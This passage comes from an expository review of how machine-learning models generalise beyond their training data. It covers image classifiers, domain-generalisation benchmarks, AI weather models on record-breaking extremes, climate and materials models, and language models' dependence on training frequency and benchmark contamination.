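The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on a random sample. Replacing some of the training photographs with renditions restored the accuracy (second row), so the lack of renditions caused the drop. The ratio between the first and third models' accuracies was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs did not close the gap.

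Very similar training images accounted for about 15% of CLIP's advantage on sketches in the 2023 experiment, whereas in this one, having seen renditions accounted for more than half of its accuracy on renditions. The two percentages measure different things, but the findings are compatible, because CLIP can recognize a sketched object without having trained on sketches of that object and still do much better if its training data includes sketches of any kind.

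The 2024 paper overstates its case when it concludes that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization" (OOD means "out-of-domain", or on kinds of images that were not in the training data). The model trained only on photographs was still much better than guessing on renditions. It also kept CLIP's full effective robustness on the three test sets of shifted photographs, which neither renditions nor unusually similar images can explain. Models that had seen more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so part of what they learned from photographs carried over.

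### Mixtures of training distributions

Researchers studying these shifts also use a second kind of convex hull, in which each point is a distribution instead of a single image. Suppose the training data come from several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. A mixture draws a fixed share of its examples from each domain. The shares are non-negative and sum to one, so the set of all mixtures is the convex hull of the training distributions.

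A version of the hull claim is a theorem when the hull consists of mixtures of domains. A model's expected error on a mixture is the weighted average of its errors on the domains, so it can't exceed its error on the worst one. If a model is wrong on 10% of photographs and 20% of sketches, its expected error on any mixture of the two is at most 20%. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a model to minimise its error on the worst domain.

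However, the guarantee covers few distributions. Mixtures of three domains form only a triangle in the enormous space of possible distributions, and a mixture of photographs and sketches contains no paintings.

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, extend the hull by allowing negative weights, as in the earlier example where two edges of a square determined the opposite corner. The weights still sum to one, but each can go down to a chosen negative limit, λ. With m training domains, the method minimises

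(1 − mλ) × worst error + λ × sum of errors.

Setting λ to 0 gives group DRO. A negative λ penalises differences between the domains, because a difference seen in training may be larger in a new domain. A simpler version adds a multiple of the errors' variance to their sum.

The main example uses handwritten digits coloured red or green, which the model must sort into 0–4 and 5–9. In the two training domains, 80% and 90% of green digits are 5–9, while in the test domain 10% are. Any mixture of the training domains gives a value between 80% and 90%, so the test domain is far outside the hull. The test distribution equals 8 times the first training distribution minus 7 times the second, since 8 × 80 − 7 × 90 = 10.

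A model that uses only colour has errors of 20% and 10% in the two training domains, so its test error is 8 × 20 − 7 × 10 = 90%. The best model that uses only shape has an error of 25% in every domain. Group DRO selects the colour model because its worst training error is lower. Risk Extrapolation with λ = −1 gives the colour model a score of 3 × 20 − 30 = 30 and the shape model a score of 3 × 25 − 50 = 25, and selects the shape model because its score is lower. The shape model makes more errors in training, but its error outside the hull is 25% instead of 90%.

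In the experiment, the variance version reached 68.7% accuracy on the test domain, against 22.3% for group DRO and 17.1% for ordinary training, which minimises average error. But according to the paper, some of its results came from tuning on the test set, which a real user can't do because the new domain is unknown during training. The method also extrapolates only along differences between the training domains, so it offers no particular protection against other kinds of change.

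### The DomainBed comparison

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) treats how to tune such methods fairly as a central question. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common test of nine training methods on seven image collections. In each test, they held out one domain and trained on the rest. They used the same search procedure to tune every method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

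In DomainBed, no method reliably beat ordinary training. On PACS, a collection of art, cartoons, photographs and sketches, ordinary training averaged 85.7% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier published result. Some of that improvement probably came from using a larger network than most earlier studies had. All the methods tested in DomainBed used the same networks, so this doesn't affect the comparison between them.

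Krueger and colleagues later ran the variance version of Risk Extrapolation on four of the collections and chose its settings by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains.

| Collection | Ordinary training (%) | Risk Extrapolation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 52.0 | 52.1 |
| VLCS (photographs from four sources) | 77.4 | 77.9 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 85.8 |
| Office-Home (everyday objects) | 67.5 | 66.7 |

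The large advantage on coloured digits disappeared, as expected, because the selection rule favours settings that do well on the training domains, where relying on colour improves accuracy. The result therefore shows that the objective isn't useful without some way to choose its settings, but it doesn't show that the objective is wrong.

DomainBed is a limited test of new domains because its networks for the larger collections had already trained on ImageNet, so photographs were familiar even when they were the hidden domain. In PACS, ordinary training scored 97.8% on hidden photographs but 79.1% on hidden sketches. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021), which compares a new method with 18 others in DomainBed, reports that the released code and random seeds did not reproduce the published figures because they led to different settings.

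### Transfer in biology

Biologists face the same problem when they use a published model on their own images. In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, a Perspective in *PLOS Biology*, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue that claims about how widely such models work are often misleading. Their clearest example is a network trained on over 3 million wildlife photographs from 18 studies across the United States. It was about 97% accurate on images from its training domain, but as low as 36% on other collections from the same region.

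They attribute this to the many ways photographs can differ, including distance, angle, background and the other species present. No finite test set can cover every combination, so accuracy on one test set doesn't establish accuracy on other photographs. The article reviews published cases and contains no new experiment, and 36% is the worst result in its example, not a typical one. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, a systematic review of AI for wildlife cameras, describes the evidence as conflicting. Some studies report steep losses at new locations, while others report that classifiers trained at many sites perform acceptably at new ones.

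O'Shea-Wheller and Murray also make a stronger claim, similar to the hull claim, that a model trained on categories such as "bottle" or "phone" will have "no ability" to identify cases outside the visual distributions it has seen. The CLIP model trained only on photographs recognised some drawings and paintings, which contradicts this. Their argument about benchmarks doesn't need such a strict claim. Even where accuracy lies along a line, the line is different for each new source of images, and at the unfamiliar hospital the ordinary test scores were a poor guide to which models would work.

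They recommend that researchers publish their test images and state the conditions under which they expect a model to work. They also want papers to link to online tools that let readers run the model on their own labelled images. A biologist could then measure the drop in performance at a particular site without knowing how far the site's photographs are from the training data.

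## Weather and materials models on extreme cases

Distance from the training data is easier to measure for temperatures than for photographs, because temperature has a natural scale. If a model is trained on data from 1979 to 2017 and the highest July temperature at some place in those years was 38°C, a 40°C July day there is two degrees above the training range.

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, an archive of past global weather reconstructed by combining observations with a physics-based model. A trained model takes the current state of the atmosphere, predicts the state some hours later, and repeats the step to forecast further ahead. Physics-based models instead solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, and those equations don't change when the weather breaks a record.

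### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The study used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 to find the record for each variable, calendar month and grid cell, then collected the cases in 2018 and 2020 that broke one. For 2020 it found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land outside Antarctica. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so these are not independent events.

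Across all cases in 2020, the AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), and its advantage was largest at short lead times. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme the actual records were. This underestimate grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme training value.

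Every record is outside the bounding box of the past values at its location, and therefore outside their hull. But the record is part of the weather to be predicted, while the model's input is the state of the whole atmosphere days earlier, which need not contain any record. Each input has so many values that nearly every new one would be outside the training hull, even on ordinary days, so hull membership can't explain why the models do worse on records.

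### Which data count as the truth

Nobody measures the weather in every grid cell, so researchers compare forecasts with a reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice. They scored the AI models against ERA5, and they scored HRES against its own analysis, the estimate of the atmosphere from which its forecasts start. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and scored every model against both ERA5 and the HRES analysis. The table gives root mean square errors for two-day forecasts of cases that broke a record in ERA5, in degrees for heat and cold and in metres per second for wind.

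| Model | Heat, ERA5 | Heat, HRES analysis | Cold, ERA5 | Cold, HRES analysis | Wind, ERA5 | Wind, HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 1.69 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 2.26 | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.91 | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

When each model is scored against its own data, HRES has an error of 0.87 on heat, while the other models have errors of at least 1.42. HRES has the largest error of the four on both heat and cold when all are scored against ERA5, but the smallest when all are scored against the HRES analysis. The same reversal occurs for temperature on ordinary days, so much of the difference in temperature errors is unrelated to records. The wind result is more robust because HRES has the smallest error under both references.

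The reference data may not explain the whole temperature result either. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of GraphCast fine-tuned on the HRES analysis, and scored both it and HRES against that analysis. HRES still did better on records, even though the fine-tuning data included the test year, which should have helped GraphCast.

### Forecasting an average

These AI models produce one forecast for each case and are trained to minimise its squared or absolute error. When several outcomes are possible, the best forecast by that measure is their mean or median, which is usually milder than the extreme outcomes.

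Suppose a day's possible temperatures follow a bell curve with a mean of 39°C and a standard deviation of 1°C, and the record is 40°C. The best single forecast is 39°C, although there is a 16% chance of a new record. On days that break the record, the average temperature is 40.5°C, so this ideal forecast is 1.5 degrees too low. On days above 41°C it is 2.4 degrees too low, and on days above 42°C it is 3.3 degrees too low. The shortfall grows almost linearly with the threshold, even though nothing caps what the model can predict. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that, for a fixed forecast situation, an ideal mean forecast always falls short on outcomes selected in this way, and that raising the threshold never reduces the shortfall. The pattern Zhang and colleagues found is therefore not enough to show that the models can't extrapolate.

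This argument doesn't explain why HRES did better, though. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) attribute its smaller errors on heat records to the fact that it simulates one possible future instead of an average. But a random draw from the same bell curve would also average 39°C, so it would be just as far below the record days on average. They also report that HRES was above the average of a set of physics-based forecasts in more than 80% of these cases, whereas a random draw would be above it only about half the time. HRES must therefore have had another advantage, such as more information about the coming weather, a tendency to run warmer, or local biases in common with the HRES analysis, which they used as the reference.

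Averaging explains why AI models forecast too few records. In the example, a record falls on 16% of such days, but the mean forecast never predicts one. Averaging should also matter more at longer lead times, because the range of possible outcomes is wider, while a record's distance from the training data stays the same. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' 2020 data, FuXi forecast 1,096 wind records two days ahead but only 38 ten days ahead, while ERA5 contained 2,676. Pangu-Weather's count rose slightly, from 1,344 to 1,452. The two models may differ because of how they were trained. According to *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), FuXi uses separately tuned models for successive five-day periods, which would encourage averaging at long range. Pangu-Weather repeatedly applies models trained to forecast no more than 24 hours ahead.

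Averaging can also lower forecast wind speeds in a way that doesn't affect temperature. The AI models predict the eastward and northward components of the wind separately. If a wind of 20 metres per second is equally likely to come from the west or the south, each component averages 10, and the combined speed is about 14. This may partly explain why the wind deficit persisted under both references.

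### Forecasting a range of outcomes

Some newer AI models are trained to produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with record-breaking weather because they learn from the same historical data. Two studies from October 2026 tested this by comparing such models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on forecasts for 2022.

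Studies like these need a score that counts false alarms, because a model that predicts records every day will look good if researchers check only the days when a record fell. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared single forecasts and found that the choice of score can reverse the ranking. HRES tended to do best when the score counted only observed extremes, while the AI models generally did better on scores that covered all cases but gave weight to extremes. The AI models' errors were mostly missed records, and those of HRES were mostly false alarms. One of the weighted scores isn't neutral either, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss.

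Van Velthoven and colleagues scored the predicted probabilities of all values beyond the record, whether or not the day set a new record. Measured against ERA5, four AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble for heat and 34% to 41% better for cold when forecasting two days ahead. At ten days ahead, the advantage shrank to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold. For wind, three of the four did better at the record boundary, but two of those lost their advantage on the most extreme winds in long-range forecasts.

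For heat, the AI models' two-day advantage grew to between 55% and 62% at a threshold two standard deviations of the yearly extremes beyond the old record. But only 28 cases passed that threshold. The physics-based ensemble had predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, and most of the AI models' gain came from fewer false alarms. On those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2, one of the best-scoring AI ensembles, had an 18% larger error than the physics-based ensemble. The evidence for cold is stronger, since 203 cases passed the same threshold and all four AI ensembles did better than the physics-based one on those cases.

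Even with the HRES analysis as the reference, Wessel and colleagues found that AI ensembles predicted record heat better than the physics-based ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the two AI ensembles. Weather station measurements supported this ranking. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to between 9% and 16%, so most of them came from a bias that could be corrected using past data.

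These results count against the view that AI models generally fail beyond local temperature records, or at least that they fail more than physics-based models do. They are weaker evidence of strict extrapolation because, as Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, a global model may have been trained on similar conditions elsewhere. For example, a record temperature in London may be ordinary in Seville.

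### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

Strong storms are rare, but they may also be harder to predict for other reasons. For example, a coarse grid blurs their small, intense centres. Comparing errors on strong and weak storms can't separate the effect of rarity from these other effects.

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun et al., 2025) compares versions of the AI model FourCastNet trained with and without tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. (A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the historical record.) The paper tests them on Category 5 storms, the strongest class. The version trained without strong cyclones was about as accurate as the full version on global weather, but it could not extrapolate from weaker storms to forecast the Category 5 storms accurately.

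The test storms, the type of network and the training loss were the same for both versions, so the missing storms must have caused the difference. The difficulty of strong storms and a loss that favours averages can't explain it. Deleting every strong storm leaves the model without examples of them and also puts the test storms further from the remaining data, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of scarcity from the effect of distance. Adding the deleted storms back a few at a time would show how many examples the model needs.

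When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in only one ocean basin from the training data, the model kept some skill on Category 5 storms there. Strong storms in other basins had evidently helped, although the test storms were stronger than any the model had seen in that basin. The 2024 rainfall in Dubai may be a similar case. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted this unprecedented event well, possibly because the event resembled past extremes in other regions. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* calls this kind of transfer "translocation". The past range at one location is therefore a poor guide to what a global model can predict there.

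Models can also do poorly where training examples are scarce, even when every variable is within its usual range. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did poorly on rare tracks with sudden turns, which storms of ordinary strength can make.

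More informative training data can improve forecasts of storm intensity, the usual weakness of global AI models. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which was trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as ordinary atmospheric data. It forecast intensity better than a specialised regional model with a far finer grid. This doesn't show that having more examples improved the forecasts, because a cyclone database can also supply more accurate intensities for storms already in the atmospheric data.

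### Making a warmer climate look familiar

Another way to handle unfamiliar conditions is to change the variables that describe them. Climate models divide the atmosphere into large cells and need a separate formula for clouds and other processes that occur within a cell. A neural network can learn this formula, but a network trained on today's climate may fail in a warmer one.

Whether a humidity value falls outside the training range can depend on how humidity is expressed. Near sea level, a kilogram of air can hold about 20 grams of water vapour at 25°C and about 25 grams at 29°C. Suppose the warmest air in the training data is at 25°C. Air at 29°C that holds 90% of its maximum contains about 23 grams per kilogram, more than any training value. But its relative humidity, the amount of vapour as a share of the maximum, is 90%, which is common in the training data.

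*Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2021), by Beucler and co-authors, applies this method to several variables. The distributions of relative humidity in three simulated climates mostly overlapped. The saturation deficit, the maximum amount of vapour minus the actual amount, did not work because it still grows with warming. In the example, the deficit at 80% relative humidity is 4 grams at 25°C and 5 grams at 29°C. Beucler and co-authors replaced temperature with the buoyancy of a rising plume of air, because subtracting the surface temperature did not work in the upper atmosphere. Networks given the new variables stayed accurate across a wide range of climates in three atmospheric models, whereas networks given the original variables tended to extrapolate poorly. These tests measured the networks' predictions directly, without feeding them back into a running climate simulation.

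For such a method to work, the new variables have to keep the information that determines the answer, and their relation to the answer has to stay the same as the climate warms. Physical knowledge helps researchers find variables that meet these conditions. Overlap between the old and new inputs isn't enough, because discarding information can also produce it.

### Materials that only seem new

Materials scientists often test extrapolation by withholding every material that contains a certain element or has a certain crystal symmetry. But a material with a withheld element can still be very similar to training materials, because neighbouring elements in the periodic table often behave alike.

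*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024), by Li and co-authors, examines more than 700 tests of this kind. Even fairly simple models based on decision trees did well on most of them. In most tests, the withheld materials were in regions of the representation space that the training data covered well. In the tests where models did poorly, most of the withheld materials were outside those regions, and larger training sets helped little or even made the results worse.

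This fits the density claim if we measure distance between representations rather than going by the names of the elements. It also shows why an average over many "out of distribution" tests can mislead. If most of the tests are easy, models will appear on average to extrapolate well and to benefit from more data, but neither is true of the few distant cases.

### Building in the physics of bonds

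Errors in machine-learned atomic potentials tend to rise as the training data become sparser. Kohata (2026), in *Generalizing Abell–Tersoff bond-order potential*, tried to limit this by giving the potential a physical form, much as a graph network can extrapolate better with the right operation built in. In his model, the energy of a bond between two atoms at distance r is

V = f(r) × [R(r) − b × A(r)],

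where R is a repulsion, A is an attraction, and f reduces the bond's energy smoothly to zero at a cut-off distance. Both R and A are exponential curves with adjustable constants. The bond order, b, measures the strength of the attraction and depends on the surrounding atoms. An atom has a limited number of electrons to share, so each of its bonds weakens as it gains neighbours. In an early version of the theory, b = 1/Zᵟ for an atom with Z neighbours. If δ is one half, b is 0.5 with four neighbours and 0.29 with twelve.

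Kohata's model learns from data how b depends on the arrangement of neighbouring atoms, but its formula sets b to 1 for an isolated pair and is designed to bring b towards 0 as atoms crowd together. The model therefore has sensible limits for very sparse and very dense materials, even without training examples of them.

Kohata compared his model with two established potentials, GAP and ACE, on a silicon data set of 2,475 structures. All three had similar accuracy there. The energy errors were 2.6 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom for Kohata's model, 1.4 for GAP and 3.5 for ACE. He then started from 2,000 random arrangements of eight atoms and used each potential to move the atoms into a stable structure. GAP and ACE both produced physically unreasonable structures and gave them lower energies than the diamond structure, which is silicon's true minimum. GAP's structures were far too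 sparse, and ACE's were far too dense. Kohata's model gave the diamond structure the lowest energy in all four training runs.

In the most extreme test, Kohata simulated liquid carbon at high pressure, using potentials trained on 17,293 carbon structures. Simulations with ACE became unstable above 300 gigapascals. Simulations with Kohata's model stayed stable at 500 and 1,000 gigapascals, and the arrangement of the atoms agreed well with quantum-mechanical calculations. ACE failed even though the bond lengths in compressed carbon are well within the range of nearest-neighbour distances in the training structures, 0.6 to 5.4 ångströms. Kohata attributes the failure to the small number of high-pressure structures in the data, but both models were trained on the same data, so this can't by itself explain why only ACE failed.

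The built-in form prevents absurd results more reliably than it gives exact ones. When Kohata trained his model on only 302 structures based on graphene and diamond, it gave smooth energy curves for two crystal types missing from the data but put their energy minima in the wrong place. In another test, he pulled single atoms away from silicon surfaces, a case the silicon data set did not cover. His model gave energy curves with the right shape, while GAP and ACE produced false barriers or minima. None of the three models predicted the correct depth.

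## Deployed language models on unfamiliar tasks

The picture is hard to test on commercial language models because their training text is secret and because text has no agreed coordinates. If zeros and ones record which word is in each position, every new text lies outside the training hull, however ordinary it is, as any new binary string would. Every correct answer to a new question would then count as extrapolation. People who use the picture to criticise language models usually assume the opposite, that the models succeed by interpolating and fail where the training data end.

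Tasks are also rarely new in every respect, so whether a task is familiar depends on which parts of it one counts. Suppose someone asks for a sorting program in a programming language invented last week and pastes its manual into the prompt. Many textbooks explain sorting, and the language's grammar resembles that of older languages, but no training text contains its new commands.

### Howard's claim

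Jeremy Howard, who helped develop an early method of pretraining language models in 2018, defended the convex hull picture on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk* in March 2026. He said that language models are good at combining existing ideas but do badly outside their training distribution. His example of combining ideas was a C compiler that Anthropic's Claude wrote in the language Rust, without access to the code of other compilers. Howard regards this as a kind of translation, because the training data contain many C compilers and a lot of Rust. He uses models for about 90% of his own code, but he says that in research they can switch abruptly from clever answers to elementary mistakes, which he takes as a sign that his task is outside the training data. He also said that the data can be combined in so many ways that nobody yet knows where the limits are.

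Howard uses "interpolation" to mean recombination rather than averaging. On his account, the compiler combines parts that occurred separately in training. Such held-out combinations can lie outside the hull, so his claim is about how far recombination can go, and the hull's geometry doesn't support it.

Critics reply that every real task is partly inside the hull and partly outside it, so nobody can sort failures into failed interpolation and failed extrapolation. Some users attribute the abrupt mistakes to missing information about the project, such as what the researcher has already tried and why it failed. Answers improve when the prompt includes this information. If these users are right, the same request can succeed or fail depending on the context in the prompt, with no change in the training data.

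### Two points and an input of 10,000

Howard compares language models to a curve fitted to points, which diverges wildly beyond the data. Polynomials do this, but ReLU networks continue in straight lines, and networks with normalisation layers often revert to a constant. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) tested how a language model continues a curve. The prompt gave two points with inputs between −5 and 5, named the type of function, and asked for the value at a new input, which could be as large as 10,000, without written reasoning.

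For three bell curves (Gaussian functions), the predictions at large inputs were correctly close to zero. For three straight lines, they broadly followed the lines. Lei and Cooper show these results only in plots, without error figures, but the predictions clearly did not move far from the correct values.

Naming the type of function made the task much easier. Two points determine a straight line, apart from rounding error. If the points are one unit apart and their values have two decimals, rounding can change the slope by 0.01 and the answer at 10,000 by 100. Many bell curves can fit the same two points, but any bell curve of ordinary width is almost zero at 10,000, so the answer there is easier to find than the answer near the peak, where the curves disagree. In the main experiments, which used inputs between −5 and 5, naming the wrong type of function made predictions worse.

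An input of 10,000 is far outside the examples in the prompt but within the training text, where the number is common and many pages describe lines and bell curves. The test therefore shows that a model can go far beyond its examples when it has already learned the rule, which is compatible with Howard's claim.

### Context-directed extrapolation

In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) argue that a language model extrapolates from "priors", the expectations it formed in training, and that the prompt selects which priors it uses. They call this context-directed extrapolation and place it between two common views, that language models merely repeat likely text and that they reason much as people do. Their use of "extrapolation" is unrelated to the convex hull.

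A model that had only learned to predict text answered 12 when given the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". Ordinary addition would give 11. One explanation is that the two examples led the model to use what it had learned about addition and then add 1. Models that have also learned to follow instructions can find the relevant priors from a description, without examples.

They argue that this has limits, because a model can use a rule that the prompt supplies or makes obvious but can't work out which generalisation a new situation needs. Their evidence includes work by Wu and others on arithmetic in base nine, where 35 + 26 is 62 instead of 61. Models did better than chance but clearly worse than in base ten. Niu and others found that models complete patterns of random tokens less reliably when the tokens are rare in the training data. Both results fit the density claim, since accuracy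 declines where relevant examples are scarce. However, much of this evidence comes from older models, and it doesn't show that the decline is permanent.

### Accuracy and training frequency

Some developers publish their training text, so researchers can count how often a number or a fact occurs in it. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, did this for the numbers in arithmetic problems. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, two worked examples and asked it to multiply a number below 100 by a number up to 50. It got 36% of the answers right. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was among the 10% most common in the training text than when it was among the 10% least common. For addition, it got 88% right and the gap was 17 points.

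The density claim predicts these gaps, but the hull claim doesn't, because all these numbers are well inside the range that the training text covers. Accuracy depended on frequency even though the rarer numbers also occurred millions of times. Common numbers are often small or round, which also makes them easier to multiply, but this can't explain why GPT-J did over 20 points better with 24 than with 23. The effect of frequency also depended on the task, and it was small when the model converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero.

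A later paper, *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024), found a similar contrast between tasks by comparing models of different sizes from one family. The larger models' output probabilities followed training frequencies more closely on factual questions, while on translation and reasoning these models produced more new text.

Recent studies still find that models answer factual questions better when the facts appear more often in the training data. *NanoKnow* (2026) sorts questions by the number of training documents that contain and support the answer. A small open model answered more than twice as many questions correctly with at least 51 such documents as with one to five. Accuracy also tended to rise with frequency when the model was given a text containing the evidence, so frequency seems to affect how well a model uses information as well as whether it remembers it.

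*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, on multiple-choice questions where guessing scores 25%. The model with 7 billion parameters scored 87% on questions about the people, places and other subjects that appeared most often in the training data, and 54% on questions about subjects that appeared exactly once. The model with 32 billion parameters scored 92% and 68%, narrowing the gap from 33 points to 24.

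Ye and colleagues also asked about events after the models' release. The three models scored between 33% and 44% on these questions, compared with 70% to 83% on questions from the training data. This gap is partly due to the method, because they had removed every question that any of the models answered correctly at least once in an open-ended version. They report that a gap of varying size remains without this filter. A model can't infer who won a later election from its training data, however well it extrapolates, so these failures show missing information rather than an inability to reason beyond the data.

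The models were also poor at recognising this lack of information. When the largest model judged whether its own answers were right, its judgements were correct about 80% to 84% of the time on questions from the training data and about 54% of the time on the new events. Asking it to reason step by step did not help much. A user therefore can't rely on such a model to report when its training data doesn't cover a question.

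A training corpus can contain every word used in a test and still prepare a model poorly for it. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares models of the same size on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Each model was trained on 60 billion tokens from a different web collection.

| Training collection | Test words seen at least once (%) | Bits per test word | Accuracy (%) |
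|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 99.99 | 11.19 | 73.7 |
| DCLM | 99.99 | 11.55 | 70.2 |
| C4 | 99.98 | 11.65 | 60.8 |

The third column gives the average number of bits needed to encode each word of the test, using a code based on word frequencies in the collection. It is lower when the test's words are more common in the collection. Ranking the collections by this measure also ranks them by accuracy, but the smaller difference in bits, between DCLM and C4, goes with the larger difference in accuracy. The collections also differ in other ways, such as how their makers selected web pages, so word frequency may not be the cause of the differences in accuracy.

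### Near-copies of test questions

Researchers call it contamination when test questions get into the training data. *Gaperon* (2025) estimates that 24% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, occur word for word in OLMo 2's training data, compared with 1% for its predecessor. On humanities questions, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 11 points higher on the copied questions than on the others. But Llama 3.1, from a different developer, had a 14-point gap between the same two groups of questions. Either Llama's training data also contained the copied questions or they are easier, so the OLMo 2 gap alone can't show how much the copies helped.

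Near-copies are harder to find. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for "semantic duplicates", which pose the same problem in different words. They searched all of the later-stage training data of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, and 1% of its pretraining data. They found semantic duplicates for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

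Researchers further trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves. The model must have learned something about this kind of problem, because memorising answers would have helped only with the duplicated half. The training data included worked solutions from a stronger model, which may also have taught Olmo 3 a better method.

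Training on the texts with the most similar embeddings, when these weren't duplicates, left accuracy between 65% and 69%. This is a problem for any version of the density claim that relies on distance between general-purpose text embeddings. Two texts about the same subject can have similar embeddings even if only one teaches the method the test requires.

Spiesberger and colleagues call the gains "shallow" because they mostly did not carry over to related tests. The evidence for this is mixed. Olmo 3 already scored close to chance on the test they paired with MuSR, so that test might have shown no gain even if the model had learned something general. Duplicates of the MBPP exercises did raise accuracy on a second programming test, from 55% to 67%.

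Their definition of a duplicate is also broad. It includes any training item that poses a more general problem or supplies the insight needed to solve the test problem, so an explanation of an algorithm can be a duplicate of many problems that the algorithm solves. Learning a general method and applying it to a new case is what people usually mean by generalisation, so finding such a duplicate doesn't show that the model merely repeated something.

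When a model's training data is secret, researchers have to estimate contamination from the model's behaviour. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) does this for questions about tax law. Gemini 3 Pro had an estimated contamination of about 90% and answered 95% of one kind of question correctly, while GPT-4.1 had about 30% and answered 86% correctly. Newer models tended to have higher contamination, but they may also be better at reasoning, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Contamination was only weakly associated with accuracy when the models translated each question into a logic program and a computer worked out the answer.

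### Familiar problems in altered form

Changing the details of a familiar problem shows whether a model depends on the problem's exact wording. Ye and colleagues tested OLMo 2 on school mathematics problems, some of which were in its training data. GSM1K contains new problems in the style of the GSM8K collection, and GSM-Symbolic changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt by models that learned only from worked solutions and by one that also had reinforcement learning.

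| Problems | In training data? | 7 billion, worked solutions | 32 billion, worked solutions | 32 billion, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K training set | Yes | 21.5 | 79.9 | 90.1 |
| MetaMath problems | Yes | 20.1 | 63.9 | 72.0 |
| GSM8K test set | No | 17.8 | 75.6 | 87.6 |
| GSM1K | No | 18.3 | 69.7 | 82.4 |
| GSM-Symbolic | No | 15.7 | 67.1 | 83.4 |

The large models did worse on the MetaMath problems, which they had seen, than on any of the unseen sets. Ye and colleagues conclude that difficulty matters more than exposure in reasoning. Exposure still has an effect when the problems come from the same source. All three models scored 2 to 4 points higher on the GSM8K training set than on its test set. On problems with new names and numbers, the large model scored below its test-set result by 8 points without reinforcement learning and by 4 points with it.

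Other alterations have much larger effects. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rearranges the text of mathematics problems. One of its prompts explains the rearrangement and tells the model to undo it before solving the problem. On one rearrangement, a Nemotron model with 7 billion parameters wrote an average of 27,000 tokens per problem and got none right. On another, a Qwen model wrote 13,000 tokens per problem and got 1% right. The paper describes these long, unsuccessful answers as a failure specific to recent open-weight reasoning models, so they are not evidence about the leading commercial systems.

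Rearranging the text doesn't change the mathematics in these problems, so the failures don't show that the models can't do the mathematics. A model must first recover the text, and if it fails at this, it never gets to the original problem. Recovering the text may also be harder for a language model than for a person, because the model reads tokens instead of letters and an unusual layout can split words into unfamiliar tokens.

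### New games and open problems

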